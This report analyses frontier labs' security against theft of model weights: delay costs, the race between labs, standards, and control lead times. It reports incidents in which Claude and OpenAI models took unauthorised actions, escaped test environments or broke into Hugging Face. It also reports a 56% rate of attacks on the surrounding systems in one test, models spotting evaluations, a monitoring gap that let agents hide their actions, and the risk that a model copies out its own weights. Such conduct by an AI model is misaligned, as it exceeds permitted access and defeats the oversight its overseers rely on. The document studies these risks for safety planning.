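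The computing bill gives a loose upper limit on the delay's direct cost. Anthropic spent about $1.5 billion a month on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or roughly $2.1 billion over six weeks. But most of that capacity stayed in use, because it also served customers and smaller research projects continued, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS (unrelated to the survey firm IANS). If research used 60% of the computing, as Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025 implies, and the delay idled a tenth of that share, the loss would be about $125 million. The one-tenth figure is invented, and Anthropic's monthly bill had probably grown by November.

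Lost sales could cost more. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would lose Anthropic about $770 million in sales at its third-quarter revenue rate of $16.8 billion. That is more than three times the $225 million the company would spend on security each year at the average ratio to revenue. The release may slip by less than six weeks, however, because Amodei said smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in Профиль.

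Amodei compared the delay with the lead it could reduce. He said the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind US ones. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about 11–23% of a six-to-12-month lead.

When research speeds up, each week of delay also loses more progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. At those speeds, a six-week delay would lose as much progress as Anthropic made in about eight to 18 weeks a year earlier.

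Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company is the only public source for the original and new dates, and that it alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The essay accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also infers that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence, because a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced index funds to buy, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay a month earlier.

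### Why a lab might wait for its rivals

AI Lab Watch argues that strong security requires coordination, because SL5 would slow development and make any company that adopted it alone less competitive. Companies therefore don't plan to adopt it. It adds that secrecy makes the problem worse, because a company can't easily prove how secure it is, and its rivals can reasonably suspect it of cutting corners.

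A simple example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose strong security would directly cost each of two labs $1 billion and reduce its expected loss from theft by $2 billion. A lab that adopts it alone also loses $3 billion in sales to its faster rival. The table shows one lab's gain or loss compared with neither lab adopting it.

| | Rival keeps weak security | Rival adopts strong security |
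|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps weak security | $0 | +$3 billion |
| Lab adopts strong security | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |

Each lab does better with weak security whatever its rival does, although both would gain $1 billion if they adopted strong security together. But if strong security saves a lab more than $4 billion, enough to cover the direct cost and the lost sales, the lab should adopt it even if its rival does not. So the argument depends on how much a lab expects to lose from theft and how much business it would lose by moving more slowly.

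Statements by former employees suggest that OpenAI's leaders have made roughly this calculation. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to The Indian Express, staff raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, expressed a similar concern in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

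These statements come from people who disagreed with management, most of whom are anonymous. The statements are good evidence that staff gave warnings, but weaker evidence of why leaders acted as they did. When asked about the complaints, OpenAI said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

The companies' published policies also make safeguards depend on rivals. AI Lab Watch quotes the relevant clauses from the 2025 versions:

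- **OpenAI** could lower its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
- **Google DeepMind** said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
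- **Anthropic** might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

These clauses show that the companies wanted a way out, but don't show whether they used it. Anthropic's clause also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. But as Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and still treats the rest of its plan to slow AI development as something the whole industry must do.

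Yet Anthropic delayed its training run without waiting for anyone. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which Amodei said probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. The claim that no lab will accept any delay alone is therefore too strong. But no lab has had to decide in practice whether to accept the much larger and lasting slowdown of SL5. Anthropic may also be freer than other labs to accept such slowdowns because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose of responsible AI development.

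### How far security pays for itself

A lab's lead is valuable, so protecting it can justify some delay. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, a six-week delay preserves more of the lead than it uses up, on average, if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 23 percentage points. For a 12-month lead, a reduction of 11.5 points is enough. The delay may also protect later models, in which case an even smaller reduction would be enough. But delay and theft may affect a lab's lead over different rivals. A US lab that delays loses ground to other US labs at once, while a theft by China would mainly reduce its lead over Chinese developers. A lab therefore has less to gain from security when its closest commercial rivals are not the likely thieves.

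AI Lab Watch adds that theft would intensify the race. If others could immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer couldn't put much effort into safety without being overtaken, so weak security now would leave a lab less free to slow down later.

Customers, recruits and governments may also reward security. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its safety policy gave it a commercial reason to build safeguards on time, because it would otherwise have to withhold new models and might lose customers. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* points out that the policy was voluntary, so the company could have changed it. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on the company's willingness to delay a launch when safeguards aren't ready.

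Amodei makes a similar argument about recruitment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name such practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The argument is also about responsible practices in general rather than security in particular. A customer who cares about the privacy of its own data may care little whether someone steals the model. AI Lab Watch claims that strong security hurts a company, with the one clear exception that it could help a lab become the US government's preferred partner.

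Better tools can reduce how much security slows research. Anthropic is replacing some third-party software with its own, and Claude is helping it do this faster, according to Mathur. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Finding and fixing flaws need not slow researchers much, but compartments and vetting restrict people whatever tools they have.

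### Standards, audits and public support

A shared rule can remove the disadvantage of being the first company to tighten security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, compares security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments, draws on interviews with 17 experts, and rates four options for AI. It concludes that common requirements can make companies more willing to invest in security if each trusts that its peers must meet the same standard.

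| Option | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation required for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Data on how secure companies became under each set of rules were too limited to show which approach works best, and the study included few current employees of AI labs.

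Industry certification would be the easiest to start. Card companies, for example, set common rules for handling payment data without waiting for government. The electricity industry also began with voluntary standards, but some companies didn't follow them fully, so the industry's standards body asked Congress for enforcement powers and received them in 2005. AI labs may also face a legal obstacle. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei thinks competitors would need a US antitrust exemption to agree on shared standards and limits on the pace of progress.

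Audits have to be good enough for rivals to believe them, and several older schemes have fallen short. Some scanning tools used to certify card-payment security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still passed. The office that enforces US health-data rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use uncertified ones. Regulators would have far fewer frontier labs to inspect than hospitals or shops, but their inspectors would need to understand state-level attacks.

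Evaluators with the same access as employees could check a lab's claims about its delays and controls, but they would also create a security problem, because each one is another insider whom the lab must vet and a spy could recruit. Mowshowitz reports that labs have not given their embedded evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Security audits could meet part of that need if they confirmed compliance without publishing how the controls work.

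A law would cover companies that refuse to join. Amodei wants legislation to stop developers from training or deploying models above set capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October 2026, under which only the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise that part.

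Strict rules may favour the largest labs, which can spread the cost over more revenue. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and resources. This is hardest for a small company with a dangerous model, because lighter rules would make it the easiest target. Rules also go out of date. US officials went more than a decade without reviewing or updating the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and an AI standard could become obsolete much faster.

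In the example with two labs, a government subsidy covering the whole $1 billion direct cost of strong security wouldn't be enough to persuade one lab to adopt it alone, because that lab would still lose $1 billion in sales. To change the lab's decision, the government would have to pay more than $2 billion, which is more than twice the direct cost. A law requiring both labs to adopt strong security would need no subsidy, and neither lab would lose sales to the other by complying.

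The law works less well if a foreign lab outside its reach takes some of the US labs' business. If each US lab lost $1.5 billion in sales that way, strong security would leave each $500 million worse off. A public payment covering the direct cost of security would turn this into a gain of $500 million. The case for combining regulation with public funding is therefore strongest when foreign competitors are close behind and have lower security costs.

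Governments can also provide help that labs can't easily buy. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about attackers, letting labs use government teams to test their defences, and widening access to official vetting programmes. With better intelligence, a lab could identify the controls that matter most and skip some that would only slow research. Faster official vetting would shorten the wait before new researchers can start sensitive work.

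## Lead times and the order of upgrades

Faster vetting might save a lab a few months on each new researcher. Other controls have much longer lead times (the time between deciding on a control and having it work) because they need a new building or a new chip design. The order of upgrades can therefore matter as much as the budget. Suppose a lab plans a year of software repairs and a three-year building project. If it orders the building first and repairs its software during construction, it finishes in three years. If it completes the repairs before ordering the building, it finishes in four years for the same spending.

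### Controls by lead time

Published lead times are rough. The first two rows of the table are estimates based partly on how quickly Anthropic made similar changes in 2026. The last row follows the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Lead time | Controls | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Deleting stray copies of the weights; requiring a second person's approval; closing a test system's route to the internet | Finding the copies and connections, then changing settings |
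| Months | Cutting the number of accounts with access; blocking outgoing traffic by default; retiring old shared systems; vetting staff in sensitive jobs | Working out what people and programs still need; interviews and background checks |
| Years | Shielded buildings; AI chips that protect data from their host computer; suppliers the lab can check; isolated networks for research | Construction, chip design, contracts and rebuilding research tools |

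After incidents it reported on July 30, 2026, Anthropic took about a month to build and deploy software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. The broader hardening effort lasted from April until early summer for most teams.

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues say this is possible only if work on buildings, hardware and new organisational skills starts now. RAND expected some of this to take longer. According to SecurityWeek, RAND said in a 2024 study that some measures could take five years, including fully isolated networks and hardware that never lets decrypted weights leave it.

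A five-year project that began in 2024 would finish in 2029, at the end of the Task Force's target period. One that began in March 2026, when the draft standard appeared, would finish in 2031. The target is therefore realistic only if labs and their suppliers had already started or can work faster than RAND expected. Thiergart had already said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that the effort was "probably about three years late". At the time, she hoped labs would have the option of SL5 within three years.

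### What money can speed up

Extra money helps most when many people can work in parallel. A lab can hire more engineers to review code, pay for a second shift of builders or employ more investigators to vet staff. It may also save time by adapting an existing site. In his proposal for IFP, Nevo wants the US government to check which government and industry facilities could be converted. He also suggests that the government share some of its technology for tamper-resistant hardware, so that chip makers don't have to develop it from scratch.

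Chip design is harder to speed up. A manufacturer has to include security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. If the manufacturer releases a new design every two years, a lab that requests a feature a month too late may wait two more years for it. Checking bundled operations in software may avoid some of the wait, but it makes the lab's systems more complex.

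Lead times for research are even less predictable. Thiergart and colleagues think reliable screening of outside data for hidden attacks will require breakthroughs that may never come. A lab can improve its chances by funding more researchers, but it can't schedule a completion date.

Spending on the wrong task may achieve nothing. If a building takes three years and suitable chips take four, finishing the building a year early only leaves it empty for longer. The lab has to find the slowest chain of tasks and spend there first. Even then, according to AI Lab Watch, reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. The site bases this on conversations with security specialists and acknowledges not knowing the details.

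Sometimes a lab has to choose a different control because the best one would take too long. Thiergart, for instance, said there wasn't time to move the whole hardware supply chain to the United States or to staff labs entirely with US citizens, and she wanted other controls to compensate.

### Planning backwards from a threshold

A lab can work out when to start a long project from the date when it expects a model to cross a capability threshold:

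start date = expected threshold date − lead time − margin for forecast error

A hypothetical lab is deciding in January 2027 whether to order a secure facility that takes three years to build. One forecast puts the threshold in January 2029 and another in January 2033. The lab wants a one-year margin. These inputs and the costs below are invented.

| Forecast of the threshold | Start date from the formula | If the lab starts now | If the lab waits two years |
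|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | January 2025 | Opens one year late | Opens three years late |
| January 2033 | January 2029 | Opens three years early | Opens one year early |

If the first forecast is right, the lab has already missed its start date but can still avoid two years of exposure by starting now. If the second is right, starting now means paying for a secure facility two years earlier than planned.

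Owning the facility costs $300 million a year, including guards and the cost of the money tied up in it. Once a model has crossed the threshold, each year without the facility adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a theft that would cost the lab $10 billion. A year's delay then costs $1 billion in expected losses, more than three times the cost of owning the facility a year too early.

Starting now gives the lab two extra years of protection for $600 million. Those years save $2 billion if the threshold comes in 2029 and nothing if it comes in 2033. The lab should start now if it thinks the 2029 date is more than 30% likely. Counting harm to outsiders would raise the total loss to $100 billion and lower the required probability to 3%.

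A lab can use the same percentages to choose its margin. Suppose its forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, so that the true date falls within a year of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. With no margin, the lab has a 50% chance of being late even if the builders finish on schedule. A margin of about six months reduces that chance to 30%, the best level for a lab that counts only its own losses. A margin of almost two years reduces it to 3%. The lab should add more time if the project itself might overrun.

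These costs don't include some disadvantages of being early. A building designed for today's computers may not have enough power or cooling for the next generation, and the lab may choose controls that turn out to be unnecessary. A late lab can reduce its risk of theft by delaying the model, but it then loses sales and research time.

Real forecasts leave little time for a three-year project. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. To have a facility ready by January 2027 with a one-year margin, the company would have had to start in January 2023, the year before RAND published its security levels. A lab that can't start in time can still plan to protect its later models.

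### Buying the ability to switch on security later

A lab can prepare strong security before deciding to use it. It builds the facility, orders the chips and sets up vetting early, but works as usual until a model needs stronger protection. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, and the draft standard sets a six-month limit.

The main advantage of preparing SL5 controls but leaving them off is that the lab postpones the cost of slower research. Suppose working under SL5 would cost a lab $3 billion a year in lost sales, while keeping the controls ready but unused would cost $300 million a year. If the lab finishes its preparations three years before it needs SL5, leaving the controls off until then avoids $9 billion in lost sales. The $300 million a year is insurance in case the lab reaches the threshold for SL5 earlier than expected.

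But the lab has to anticipate when a model will cross the threshold. If it waits until then to start switching on the controls, and this takes six months, its expected losses in the earlier example would be $500 million. Moving the weights to a secure network also won't help if a thief has already copied them from the ordinary one. To avoid this delay, the lab could start switching on the controls at a lower level of capability that it expects a model to reach at least six months before the main threshold.

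Controls that staff have never used may also fail when the lab needs them. Researchers might discover that half their tools don't work without the internet, or that only three people know how to approve a software update. Regular trials would reveal such problems, although they would take up some of the research time that the lab hoped to save. Managers might also put off the decision to turn on the controls, because it would come when a new model gives the lab its greatest chance to get ahead.

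Nevo's proposed pilot sites could provide a smaller version of this option. Besides testing equipment and training staff, they could serve as "emergency" facilities for models that developers find are critical only after training them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes SL5 sites for running trained models and argues that developers can build them today with proven technology. The design includes data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and formal methods, which check mathematically whether critical components behave as specified.

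RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. They also don't protect a model during training, since a thief could copy the weights before they reach the secure site. Still, RAND's proposal suggests a sensible order in which a lab could first build a small site to run a critical model, then use what it learns to plan a larger one for training.

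### Leaving some work until AI makes it cheaper

Some long projects should start later. AI Lab Watch expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically before labs need SL5, and suggests that companies should perhaps concentrate on other tasks for now. Reviewing and rewriting old code are good candidates to postpone, because AI systems already do much of this kind of work. Construction and personnel vetting are worse candidates, because AI can't shorten the time concrete takes to set and will probably do less to shorten vetting interviews.

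Waiting still leaves a lab exposed to theft. If rewriting a set of old programs costs $100 million today and will cost half as much next year, postponing the work saves $50 million. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the delay is worthwhile only when leaving the old programs in place adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of theft that year. A lab should immediately fix a known flaw in the software that guards its weights, but it might wait to rewrite an internal program that an attacker has little reason to use.

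AI Lab Watch also recommends starting with work that makes later automation possible. One example is Anthropic's goal of having comprehensive central records of its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. AI can then search these records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If a lab waited for better AI tools before it started keeping records, those tools would have little to examine.

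### Attackers get better tools too

The main objection to waiting is that attackers can use the same advances. Nevo expects them to do so sooner than defenders, who often have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and coordinate its rollout across critical systems. An attacker can try the tool on existing flaws straight away. A lab could therefore be more exposed at first, even if AI eventually helps both sides equally.

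Thiergart gave an early example in *Security*. In May 2025, someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. She said people had considered this a relatively high bar for a model.

In a later case, according to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. The incident shows that a leading model can act against real systems outside its instructions, but not how much such a model would help a criminal gang or how quickly that help is growing.

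Better tools change who can carry out the operations in each attacker tier. A gang that uses AI to replace dozens of specialists could mount an attack that once required a state. If AI halved the cost of an operation every six months, a rate chosen only for illustration, a $10 million operation, the ceiling for OC4, would fall to $1 million, the ceiling for OC3, in 20 months. After three years it would cost about $156,000. A lab should therefore plan for the attackers it will face when a facility opens as well as those it faces when construction begins.

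The criminal and state tiers won't merge completely. AI can help a gang find software flaws and write convincing messages, but it can't give the gang police powers, a spy in a chip factory or the ability to intercept a country's telephone traffic. A lab should therefore expect criminals to catch up with states first in attacks over a network. That makes it more urgent to finish software controls with lead times of weeks or months, even while a building intended to stop states is under construction.

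Faster AI progress would both strengthen attackers and bring the capability threshold closer, leaving the lab less time to prepare. Because these two risks would rise together, the lab needs a larger margin than if they were unrelated.

### Planned upgrades and upgrades forced by incidents

Anthropic tried both approaches in 2026. It planned the April effort before the summer's incidents, so it could choose which weaknesses to deal with first. But the effort required product teams to stop developing most new features.

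On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left with internet access. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents, but admits that its April effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For these tests it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

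Anthropic then had to stop work at short notice. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and asked outside evaluators to check that each environment was sealed before starting. These measures might have been less disruptive if they had been in the April plan.

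OpenAI also appears to have reordered its work after an incident. It reportedly moved engineers to security infrastructure a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The incidents at both companies involved models attacking outside systems, not thieves taking weights, so they are weak evidence of how likely theft is. But they show how an incident can influence the order of upgrades. It can reveal a gap that planners missed and give managers a reason to accept delays. It also draws attention to whatever has just failed and to repairs that staff can finish quickly, rather than to slower projects such as a shielded data centre, which can't be built in a month.

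Planned work can also delay long projects. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed an inventory of what extreme security would require, due May 15, to September 30 so that it could speed up general security improvements. The company judged that those improvements would do more for safety, which may have been right if many simple weaknesses remained. But if a building or chip order depended on the inventory, that order could have been delayed by the same four and a half months.

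### Published milestones

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer publishing dated security goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap and *Previous goals* list the original dates, later changes and the company's own judgement of whether it succeeded.

| Goal | Target date | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed; Anthropic announced this on April 2 |
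| List the components needed for extreme security and make a first estimate of costs and timelines | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | September 30, 2026 | Broadly achieved |
| Keep comprehensive records of critical AI development and use AI to analyse them | January 1, 2027 | Still in progress |
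| Complete a strong majority of a list of major security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Still in progress; goals for data-centre security and computing platforms added |

For its first projects, Anthropic chose a small simulation of research under extreme security and the prototype for checking answers. It left out several of its original ideas, including a pilot of continuous staff vetting, a study of confidential computing throughout research and development, and a plan to protect its most valuable algorithmic insights. The company has since begun signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes, and has already found one extremely rare but harmless fault this way.

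Anthropic's simulation produced useful information, but less than the company had planned. Anthropic built test environments to measure how isolated networks affect productivity, and looked at the systems that would take longest to change. It didn't focus on matching physical security controls, which include some of the slowest work in the draft SL5 standard. Staff and the board can see an unredacted roadmap, but the public update gives no productivity results, costs or lead times that other labs could use to plan their own upgrades.

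Anthropic's views on isolated networks may have changed during the project. In May, the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had begun putting the necessary controls into production and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements may not conflict, because running models in isolation is easier than moving all research there.

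The remaining dates are tight by Anthropic's own forecast. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal isn't due until July 1, 2027, and Anthropic promises only a strong majority of the listed improvements by then. None of the public goals gives a date for reaching SL4 or SL5.

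Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable list of dated security goals. Their 2025 policies linked stronger security to capability thresholds but included no start dates for the slowest work. Yet OpenAI has announced that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues. If a facility takes three years to build and had to be ready by January 2028, work on it would have needed to start in January 2025, even with no allowance for delays.

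## Weight security against other safety work

A lab that starts its long security projects now will need engineers for them while it also needs engineers for other safety work. It can use its next engineer, block of computing power or week of delay to prevent theft, or it can use them for alignment research, safeguards against misuse by customers, evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) or monitoring the model in use. No published ranking appears to cover all of these. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked security projects only against one another.

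### Which resources compete

Security and other safety work compete least for money at the richest labs. A small developer might have to dismiss an alignment researcher to pay for a guard, but a company with Anthropic's cash doesn't.

Theft prevention and other safety work compete for some of the same staff. A specialist in shielded buildings can't do alignment research, and few alignment researchers could design a secure chip. But the engineers who run training clusters can either isolate networks and remove old accounts to prevent theft, or build test environments and monitoring tools for other safety work. These engineers are probably the scarcest resource the two share.

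Most weight security uses little computing power, while monitoring uses a lot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which would be $200 million on $1 billion of computing. Monitoring therefore competes for chips mainly with alignment experiments, product research and customers.

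During a delay, engineers can harden a cluster while researchers test models. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and used smaller runs to check its safeguards and study how its models behaved.

Security can also hold up safety research. When OpenAI tightened its rules that summer, many research jobs had to stop until staff moved them to approved environments. The company moved safety and alignment jobs first, which limited the loss. A permanent restriction, such as an isolated network, would slow alignment researchers indefinitely.

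### The case for putting weight security first

AI Lab Watch makes this case most directly, arguing that protecting very powerful models only at SL3 or SL4 would add a lot of existential risk compared with perfect security.

One reason is that most other safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model at its Critical level for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI backs up those refusals with classifiers that look for abuse and stricter rules for risky accounts. A stolen copy would have neither safeguard, and the thief could retrain it to stop refusing.

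Preventing theft protects the value of other safety work. Suppose misuse safeguards prevent $1 billion of harm a year, but there is a 20% chance that a thief will give the same users an unprotected copy of the model. The expected benefit of the safeguards falls to $800 million a year.

The other reason, which AI Lab Watch gives, is that a developer can't use its lead to slow down for safety if rivals can immediately steal its model. This argument works only if the developer would slow down once its lead was secure. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up weeks of progress for safeguards in 2026, which is some evidence that they would, but neither has shown that it would give up many months.

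AI Lab Watch doesn't think labs need such strong security yet. It is concerned with future models that greatly speed up AI research, but it wants labs to start preparing early, as do Nevo and the SL5 Task Force.

### The case against

Some of RAND's experts doubt that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, a lab would do more good by preparing for a theft than by trying to prevent one. For example, it could help software companies fix flaws before a thief can use the stolen model to find them.

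Rivals may also catch up even if a lab protects its weights perfectly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list many ways that algorithmic insights can leak, and a state with those insights and enough chips and engineers can train its own model.

Many AI dangers don't involve theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of labour markets. Weight security mainly reduces malicious use that depends on a stolen copy. It does almost nothing about a misaligned model that its owner runs, or about an owner who misuses a model.

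OpenAI's plans for Astra reflect this. The company said the model could cause severe harm through hacking if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions itself. It didn't list theft separately, although a thief would be one kind of malicious user. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face without anyone having stolen a model.

OpenAI based a test on that incident, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and checking whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Perfect weight security would not have lowered the 56% rate. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from the company selling the model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

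One important exception is that a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights to computers outside the lab, and an egress limit would hinder the model as much as it would hinder a human thief.

### How soon open models catch up

The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could get without stealing. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by a few months. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. An earlier estimate was three months.

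Other measures give different lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open one. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports an estimate by Mozilla based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures only hacking ability.

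| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models, length of tasks, data to September 1, 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Best open model, general ability, December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open model, general ability, December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open model, hacking ability | 6–7 months | Barry |
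| Chinese models behind US models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures may understate how far ahead a stolen model would be. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. On that basis, a four-month gap could be nearly eight months. The post also notes that private testers often run open models through outside providers, which may make those models look worse than they are.

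The table also compares only released models, and a thief might steal a model before its release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months. If open models then needed another four months to catch up, someone who stole Mythos at the start of that period would have been about eight months ahead of them.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla promotes open models, and Epoch's two estimates suggest that the lag has grown slightly.

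Even models that lag behind the frontier can be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Preventing the theft of a closed model with the same abilities wouldn't stop such attacks.

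An attacker who steals a model's weights still needs enough computing power to run them. The open model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 TB, and Mozilla's suggested setup for it needs at least 64 AI chips. Most people who download it can't use it at full size. A small gang that stole a frontier model would have the same problem unless it could rent or hijack enough computing power. A state would have much less trouble running one.

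A lag of a few months can still matter. If a lab gives defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, they can fix those flaws before attackers have a similar model. Theft of the weights takes away that advantage. The lag may also depend partly on security, because some of the followers' progress may come from stolen insights or imitation. If so, better protection would lengthen the lag and make the weights more worth protecting.

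### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Strong security can make it harder for outsiders to discover that a lab's other safeguards don't work. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

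A lab that kept such reviewers out to protect its insights might never have learned of the problem. OpenAI has also said that testing by US and UK government institutes improved its products' security and its safeguards against biological misuse.

Outside testing carries its own risks. OpenAI reports one incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. In another, the testing company Irregular meant to keep models offline but misconfigured the environment. Labs and testers can reduce these risks by isolating test environments better, without keeping the results secret.

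How much security conflicts with outside scrutiny depends on what the outsiders need to see. They can study a model's answers through an interface that hides the weights, but studying its internal workings or looking for gaps in the lab's monitoring requires much deeper access, which brings insider risk.

It is possible to support strong security and still want labs to be open about their plans. AI Lab Watch criticises Anthropic and its competitors for being opaque about how they plan their security. It wants each company to say publicly what level of security it would choose if it had no competitors, and to admit when it falls short. A company could do that without revealing anything useful to a thief.

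### The 2026 containment pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026 because its models might escape their test environments or attack other systems. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28.

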